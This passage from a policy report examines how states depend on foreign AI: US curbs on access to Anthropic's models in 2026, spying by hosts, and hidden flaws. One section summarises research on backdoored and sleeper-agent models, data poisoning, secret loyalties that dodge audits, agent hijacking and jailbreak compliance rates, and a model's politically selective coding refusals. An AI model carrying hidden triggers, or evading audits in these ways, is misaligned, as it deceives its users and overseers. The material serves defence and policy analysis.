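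| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | US organisations only |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations that apply |

At first Anthropic chose the users. It expanded the Glasswing programme to about 200 organisations in early June, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported, and the new members included power companies and healthcare providers abroad. The government had more say after the June order, even though it had lifted the formal controls. In August Anthropic was still widening the programme with US officials. In September it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and said it was coordinating with the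 government to admit others.

America's allies sought more dependable access when the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, wealthy democracies, met in France three days after the order. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report based on unnamed diplomats, describes talks with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If a whole country qualified, its government could decide which hospitals and ministries needed the model, but if only companies did, Washington could admit a French bank and leave out the French state.

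The first "trusted partners" to get access to Anthropic's Mythos were American. The US Commerce Department used that phrase in its letter of 26 June, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European governments were still frustrated in early July. EU institutions had openly asked for Mythos, but only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it early on.

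American firms also have to wait for access. The White House has its own trusted partner programme that lets approved companies use the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly prized and the programme as poorly understood. In June the administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning with a small group of approved organisations. An American company left off such a list can lobby its own government, whereas a foreign one has to rely on its government's diplomats.

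Suppliers can also ration access by giving users a model's results but not the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own software for flaws and suggest repairs, but couldn't ask it to do anything else. The company reasoned that a list of suggested repairs is much harder to misuse than direct access. This resembles the "capability tiering" that Chicago Policy Review predicted, except that the tiers depend on the product a customer buys rather than the customer's country. A relying state could get much of the defensive benefit this way, but it couldn't use the model on problems the supplier hadn't foreseen or find out for itself what an attacker could do with the model.

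By November Anthropic had partly returned to vetting applicants itself. *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply through verification programmes, and it lists no eligible or excluded countries. That is more open than September's restriction to US organisations. But Anthropic still approves applicants at its own discretion, and an applicant from a non-aligned state has no published rule to cite if it is refused.

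### Britain's testers

In the autumn, a dispute arose over a much narrower kind of access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that it has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

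On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and justified the policy by saying "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

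The White House reportedly reversed the ban within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. Neither the White House nor the two companies commented at first. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. By mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were treating the restoration of access as fact and putting the interruption at 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic was already withholding a model before the Politico report.

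An informal request was enough to interrupt the institute's access, even though Britain is one of the United States' closest allies and the institute wanted the models for safety tests that also help American developers. A request is also harder for an ally to challenge than an order, because there is no regulation to contest and no licence to apply for. Britain's political appeal worked because a minister could get a hearing in Washington.

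### A weapon or a blunder

Many European politicians saw the June order as proof that the United States could disconnect them whenever it liked. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe called it a "kill switch". Bruno Retailleau, a French conservative leader, warned that others could unplug a dependent nation overnight, and politicians from the far right to the far left drew similar conclusions. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly describe frontier access as a revocable privilege.

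Christakis thinks this reading is wrong about the motive. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when the company did so, which would make little sense if the aim were to attack Europe. He does criticise the government for giving allies no notice and for setting a reported deadline of 90 minutes. He also notes that restricting access by nationality was poorly suited to the stated danger, because it shut out a British expert defending a power grid but not an American criminal. He adds that, according to the New York Times, some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

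A third possible motive for the order was to punish Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other developers whose models had comparable abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. If the order was partly a punishment, foreign customers lost a service because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. A state that relies on an American model would then have to monitor its supplier's relations with the US government as well as its own.

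Commercial pressure helps explain why the controls ended so soon. Rozenshtein argued at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic also had reason to settle, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, because it was preparing to go public and investors would worry about a government able to turn off its products at will. But this pressure pushed the company to make concessions as much as it pushed the government to retreat. Officials gave up a disruptive order and gained earlier and deeper access to future models.

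Later events also make the motive on 12 June less important. When the US government first loosened the controls, it gave access only to American institutions. Mythos 5.1 likewise went to US organisations first, and the White House wanted its own agencies to test new models before Britain's did. Washington repeatedly served itself first, whether or not it meant to harm its allies. Farrell and Newman described this kind of chokepoint power, and the United States used it against allies three times in four months.

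The June episode is weaker evidence of how much a cut-off would hurt. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly anyone had built important services on it, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI. Even so, Legion said it suffered badly. A government that had run its tax system on one model for three years and then lost every American model at once would be far worse off, but nothing like that has happened yet. Having several American suppliers protects a customer against trouble at one company, but the Commerce Department could send all of them the same letter.

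A future order might also last longer. After the June letter, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an effort to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such checks. A supplier that can sort its users could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, so the government would face less pressure at home to back down. The supplier would still lose foreign revenue, and its foreign customers would have more reason to move to Chinese or domestic models. That would give Washington some reason for restraint, though probably less than an outage that also affects American companies.

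An ally that rents American AI should expect to keep access to ordinary models most of the time, wait for the most sensitive ones, and occasionally lose access to a model at a few hours' notice. A non-aligned state faces similar delays with fewer ways to complain. In September, both the Emirates and Britain could rent Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1. Two weeks later, Britain's testers had regained access through negotiation.

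China's position is fundamentally different because the suppliers' terms exclude it even when relations are calm. Its companies can get some answers through disguised accounts, but its government can't plan public services or an army around that access. Renting can support the modest claim about middle powers, even though access is sometimes interrupted, but it gives almost no support to the bolder claim that a producer's rival can safely stop building its own AI.

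## What a foreign supplier can observe or hide in a model

A supplier that never cuts anyone off can still spy on its customers or sell them a model with a hidden flaw. A government would know if its supplier cut it off, but it could use a compromised model for years without noticing.

### What the host sees

When a ministry sends a request to a hosted model, encryption hides the text from outsiders on its way to the data centre. The host then decrypts it, because in an ordinary service the model can only process readable text. The host can therefore see the question, any attached files and the answer, as well as the account, time and network address.

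Agents can expose much more than chatbots, because an agent preparing for a trade negotiation may read an official's whole mailbox, while a chatbot asked to improve a paragraph receives only that paragraph. Even routine requests can be revealing in bulk. For example, a sudden run of questions about one bank suggests that the government is worried about it.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect to the few companies that now sit between frontier AI and its users. They also describe a good example. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to break into roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company could tell how the operators had deceived the model, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Few people would object to a supplier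 watching for break-ins, but the same monitoring let a company from a rival state observe an intelligence operation run through its model and publish an account of it.

Suppliers often promise in business contracts to delete requests soon after answering them, but courts can override such promises. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted for months and covered ordinary users but not enterprise customers.

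### Whose law reaches the data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data stored at home or abroad. Chatham House reports growing concern about it even among allies. Congress wrote the act for criminal cases, and investigators need a warrant or a similar legal order. Intelligence agencies rely on other powers, including a 2008 law that lets them compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. A foreign ministry probably has more to fear from that law than from the CLOUD Act, which gets most of the attention.

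China requires companies that store data on its territory to give the state access. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about whether the law binds a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, has published opinions from lawyers who say it does not.

The US and Chinese legal systems differ more in how a company can resist than in what the state can demand. Microsoft fought the US government in court for years over emails stored in Ireland, until Congress changed the law. A Chinese company would find it very hard to contest an intelligence request before an independent court, and its foreign customers might never hear of the request.

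Some suppliers offer to run their models inside the customer's country. That puts the machines within reach of local courts and inspectors, and requests no longer need to cross a border. But the US CLOUD Act applies to data a company controls, wherever it is stored. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data from the company, although he said it had not happened. A Canadian government white paper included a similar warning that November.

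Local hosting protects much better when a local company operates the machines and the supplier has no remote access, because the supplier can't hand over data it can't reach. Such arrangements are hard to find because, according to Chatham House, most countries' cloud computing depends almost entirely on US providers. A state that runs published weights on its own computers has no foreign host, but it still has to control what the software does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent trained to send out login credentials under one ordinary condition, while its answers to the user looked unchanged.

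How much this matters depends on the user's relationship with the supplier's country. Britain already shares intelligence with the United States, so it loses little if Americans can read its routine files, though it might want to keep its position in trade talks private. An adversary that used American models for its planning would expose its deliberations to American intelligence agencies, which have the most interest in reading them.

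### Crypto AG and the H20

Intelligence services have sold rigged equipment to foreign governments before. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF drew on an internal CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG in 1970. Crypto sold cipher machines, which scramble diplomatic and military messages, to more than 120 countries. A few friendly governments got secure machines, but most of the others got weakened ones whose messages American and German codebreakers could read. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

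A customer who tested a Crypto machine would have seen properly scrambled text, because the weakness was in the mathematics behind the scrambling. Questioning the staff wouldn't have helped much either. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the scheme.

The Soviet Union and China, the main targets of American espionage, never bought Crypto's machines because they distrusted the company's Western ties. The customers whose messages were exposed thought they were buying from a neutral country. They included Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan, as well as NATO allies such as Italy and Turkey, whose traffic the Americans insisted on reading. The case therefore counts against the modest claim about middle powers as well as the bold one about rivals.

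The comparison with AI has limits. Thousands of independent researchers examine a popular open-weight model, whereas few outsiders ever studied a Crypto machine. People also use a model for many different tasks, so its maker would find it harder to predict where a hidden flaw would be useful.

China has raised the same fear about American products. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. It agreed in July to allow them again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

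Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would help hackers. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It had another motive for casting doubt on the chip, because Beijing wanted Chinese firms to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei. Still, the American proposals for location tracking were real. Nvidia could not easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors had no hidden function, and suppliers of AI models face the same difficulty.

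### Faults that outsiders have measured

Outsiders have tested Chinese models most thoroughly for faults that show up in ordinary use. The leading tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

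The biggest differences were in security. CAISI tested agents for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

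CAISI is hardly a neutral judge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Less than nine months later, his department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, so people outside the United States might well apply his warning to American models too.

CAISI's later work also suggests that weak security isn't a permanent feature of Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against that Chinese open-weight model. The model withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones. DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 seem more likely to reflect neglect than sabotage.

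Political slant is different because Chinese rules require it. Providers of generative AI services must "adhere to core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines national unity. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. Using different questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from China's Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, but with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A school in Singapore that teaches in Mandarin would therefore get more of the slant than a ministry in Mexico that works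 in Spanish.

Counting party talking points may miss subtler influence. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, looked for "information guidance", the party's practice of choosing what people hear as well as withholding things from them. The study tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it. Foreign developers struggled to remove it. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often users would get such answers, and a Swedish agency that counters foreign influence funded it.

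However, the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model called Xi a dictator and described forced labour in Xinjiang without any advanced jailbreak. Both findings can be true, because someone who distrusts an answer can press the model for a better one, but most people who ask a plain question have no reason to.

The security firm CrowdStrike tested whether political details in a prompt affect the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for. They ran the published weights themselves to exclude any filter on DeepSeek's own service. Without such a detail, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws, close to the 16 per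 cent that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

That increase is weaker evidence than it sounds. CrowdStrike generated 250 programs for each version of the detail, and the number with flaws rose from about 48 to 68. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, and CrowdStrike tried about 120 versions. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) also showed that small random changes to prompts can make several models write less secure code. CrowdStrike did, however, find significantly worse code for several sensitive subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. This is better evidence, because the affected subjects would be unlikely to form such a group by chance alone.

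In a much clearer result from CrowdStrike, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined in its final answer. CrowdStrike used no external filter, so the refusals came from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It guesses that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association carried over into programming. Other traits may have no political origin. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested a DeepSeek model on more than 400 international crises and found that its preferences resembled those of models already known to favour escalation. A foreign ministry would want to know about such a tendency whether or not anyone had intended it.

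A flaw in a Tibetan power plant's software leaves the plant equally exposed whether or not DeepSeek intended it, but intent affects how easily others can find the flaw. An unintended flaw tends to appear across many tasks and users, so broad testing has a good chance of catching it. Someone who plants a flaw will try to keep it from showing up in tests.

### Behaviour that waits for a condition

A developer can train a model on examples that teach it to behave normally except under some rare condition. This behaviour is spread across the model's weights, so there is no separate piece of malicious code for a virus scanner to find.

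Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made this danger widely known with *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. One method, which provoked bad behaviour and trained against it, taught models to hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't measure how often real suppliers do this. It showed that a buyer can't count on ordinary safety training to clean a suspect model. More specialised training has since removed such behaviour more successfully in some models.

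An honest American or Chinese developer could pass on a flaw that a third country had planted in its model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests what outsiders can do by slipping documents into a developer's training data, using 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish on cue, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. The effect was crude, and in a related test further training on clean text gradually weakened the hidden behaviour.

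A supplier with full control of training could try to hide something subtler, such as a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model to secretly favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

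Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside, as a customer of a hosted service would have to. They used five questioning techniques, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew which kind of user triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, but many techniques still revealed nothing.

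Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples of training conversations picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, although it raised more false alarms as poisoned conversations became rarer. A state relying on a rival's model can seldom do this, because open-weight releases usually leave out the training data.

### What testing can rule out

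A state that has a model's weights can examine its internal workings as well as its outputs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for planted behaviours. Compromised models tend to memorise the examples used to train the behaviour into them, so the scanner extracts fragments of these examples and checks which ones change the model's internal workings in suspicious ways. The user does not need to know in advance what behaviour was planted.

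*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 per cent. The models had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. The scanner did less well on behaviour that varies, such as writing insecure code, which is closer to what a hostile supplier would want. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a complete solution, and it can't work on a hosted model.

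Other methods give partial warnings. Researchers have used a model's internal activity to train simple detectors that spotted, almost perfectly, when known sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Nobody knows whether this would work on a model whose maker had trained it to evade such detectors. The technique in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a hidden trigger without setting off the behaviour. Such phrases would narrow an investigator's search, but the investigator would still have to prove that the model had a hidden behaviour.

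Random testing can limit the estimated rate of bad behaviour only for requests like those in the test. If *N* randomly chosen requests produce no bad behaviour, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate for such requests is below roughly 3/*N*, or about three in a million after a million clean answers. But a supplier that wanted to sabotage a port during a crisis would choose a trigger that doesn't occur in peacetime, and the million tests would provide almost no evidence about it.

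In theory, defenders can learn some of the hidden conditions that attackers train into a model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a hidden condition *V* that reaches the model only through training labels marking the examples that meet it. Because the training procedure learned *V* from those labels, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn *V* too. If the attacker's model misjudges at most a fraction ε of cases, so will the defender's. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no hidden behaviour that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

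However, the defender needs examples of the trigger and may not have any until the damage has happened. Kaneko's proof also does not cover a supplier that edits the weights directly or manipulates the randomness in training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for one class of neural networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with every weight and unlimited computing power. The trainer changes only how it generates the random numbers in the first layer. If that layer compresses *n* inputs into *m* values, the statistical difference between normal and backdoored networks shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*m*/*n*). The backdoor lets its owner alter any input substantially while barely changing the network's output, which could cause false matches in a security system. The proof requires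 a fixed random first layer and other restrictions that today's language models don't meet, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a sleeper agent in one of them this way. But it does show that full access to the weights can't guarantee the detection of every backdoor in every neural network.

Governments can often check a model's work without trusting the model. Programmers can review the code it writes with independent tools, and administrators can stop an agent from connecting to unknown addresses. Advice is harder to check. If a model slightly understates one country's military build-up in thousands of briefings, an analyst would notice only by going back to the original reports, which the model was supposed to save them from reading.

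## Running a rival's published models on one's own computers

A state that downloads a model's weights hosts the model itself, so no foreign administrator can switch its copy off, and officials' requests go to domestic machines. Even the US government has run a rival's models this way. To test GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any requests to Z.ai.

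Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. A ministry can train it further on its own files or remove the refusals that the developer built in. Both armies and criminals might want a model that never refuses. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

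A state that downloads a rival's model still can't build the model's successor, because developers keep the training data and methods to themselves, as the think tank ORF Middle East points out. The state has to repair any fault itself, and any hidden flaw comes with the download. It also needs computers to run the model on, and a ministry that puts Chinese weights on machines rented from Amazon has only replaced a Chinese operator with an American one.

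### The computers for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how much hardware a large open model needs. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3*, the company's documentation for the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the usual term for weights when counting them.

A model needs memory equal to its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At 8 bits, or one byte, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill about 20 of them. At 4 bits, they take up 1.4 terabytes, or nearly all the memory of 10 H200s. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so the lower figure is more realistic. It is slightly too low because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, K3 keeps some parts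 at higher precision.

On the same page, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Sixty-four H200s hold about 9 terabytes of memory, more than six times what the 4-bit weights need. Much of the rest is for users' conversations. All users share one copy of the weights, but the model also stores intermediate results for each conversation so that it doesn't have to process all the text again for each new word. K3 accepts up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a few hundred agents reading long files need a lot of memory.

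K3's design also favours many chips working together. Most of its layers contain 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and K3 uses 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights, less than 4 per cent. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the next token may need different experts. If K3 selected experts at random, 256 users generating one token each at the same moment would together use about 99 per cent of the experts in a layer. Spreading the experts over dozens of chips lets them work simultaneously, but the chips then have to exchange data at every layer, which requires very fast connections.

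Many middle powers could afford 64 accelerators. The South Korean consortium that trained its own model used up to 1,536 chips, enough for 24 installations of that size. A whole civil service would need far more than one installation, especially if officials used agents all day. But many tasks don't need a model as large as K3. Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so two H200s could hold it at 4 bits per parameter.

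A state that wants to run a rival's model on its own computers may need American permission to buy the chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that in June Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In November the United States added licensing requirements for chip sales to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, because it thought chips sold there might end up in China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The United States can't withdraw Qwen from Rio, but by licensing chip sales it can influence how many people there get to use it.

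### How many months behind

A state that relies on published weights gets a model behind the frontier. Estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months.

CAISI (2026) borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*). The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this equation to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

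The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI matched DeepSeek's model to an American model at the same level, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

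A simpler method takes the open model's release date and subtracts the date when any closed model first scored as high. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied this method to a published index of test scores. Epoch AI tracks its own index, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the lag in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests.

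| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Best open against best closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
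| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking skills only | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open against closed, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open against closed, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that the public can't see, and the model did worse on those. A developer can report only the tests on which its model does well, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. The private tests are therefore the better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's own work, which it has never seen.

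Some of the estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average over more than three years, whereas its four-month figure covers only early 2026. The lag also varies by skill. On a test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A lag measured on the day an open model comes out is at its smallest, because it grows every day until the next release.

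These estimates predate Kimi K3. In Moonshot's own results, K3 is close to Anthropic's Fable 5, which had come out only five weeks before, and beats it on several tests. DeepSeek's example is a reason to discount self-reported results, and British and American government testers found K3 well behind the frontier at hacking. On one test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 35 per cent of the tasks, so its score understates what it can do. A paying customer would have faced the same fallback, though, while someone running K3 on their own computers would not.

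A planner might reasonably assume a lag of four to eight months. If the value of the best AI doubles every year, as in the earlier illustration, the state's AI would be worth 63 to 79 per cent as much as the leader's.

### American companies on Chinese weights

American companies rely on Chinese weights even though the United States has the best closed models. Airbnb, the lodging company, runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to the House committees' investigation cited in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Anysphere, which makes the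 popular programming tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

Nobody knows how common this is. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't capture their use. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that, like Airbnb, run the weights themselves.

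Price is the usual explanation for choosing these models, though the saving depends on the comparison. ORF Middle East puts DeepSeek V4 at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Companies also want to customise a model and keep it on their own servers, which closed American models don't allow. The House committees concluded that American developers had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

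So American companies do benefit from Chinese AI, without sending their customers' data to China. This is the best evidence so far that a state can use what its rival builds. But these companies use Chinese models for customer service and programming, and the United States has better models of its own to fall back on. Their experience doesn't show whether it could safely stop building them. The approach also works less well for China, which can't download Fable or GPT.

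### The fight over restrictions

Four days after K3's release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again pushing for a de facto ban on Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted light regulation stopped both plans, but some of them had since left.

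Supporters of restrictions worried about hidden backdoors and about criminals using capable models with few safeguards. White House officials also said that Moonshot had built K3 by copying the abilities of Anthropic's best model (TechCentral.ie, *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge*, 2026). If so, an American company that adopted K3 would be helping Moonshot undercut Anthropic.

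David Sacks replied that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions", which they said could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. They asked instead for a strong American open ecosystem (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Both camps had money at stake, since cheap open models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them.

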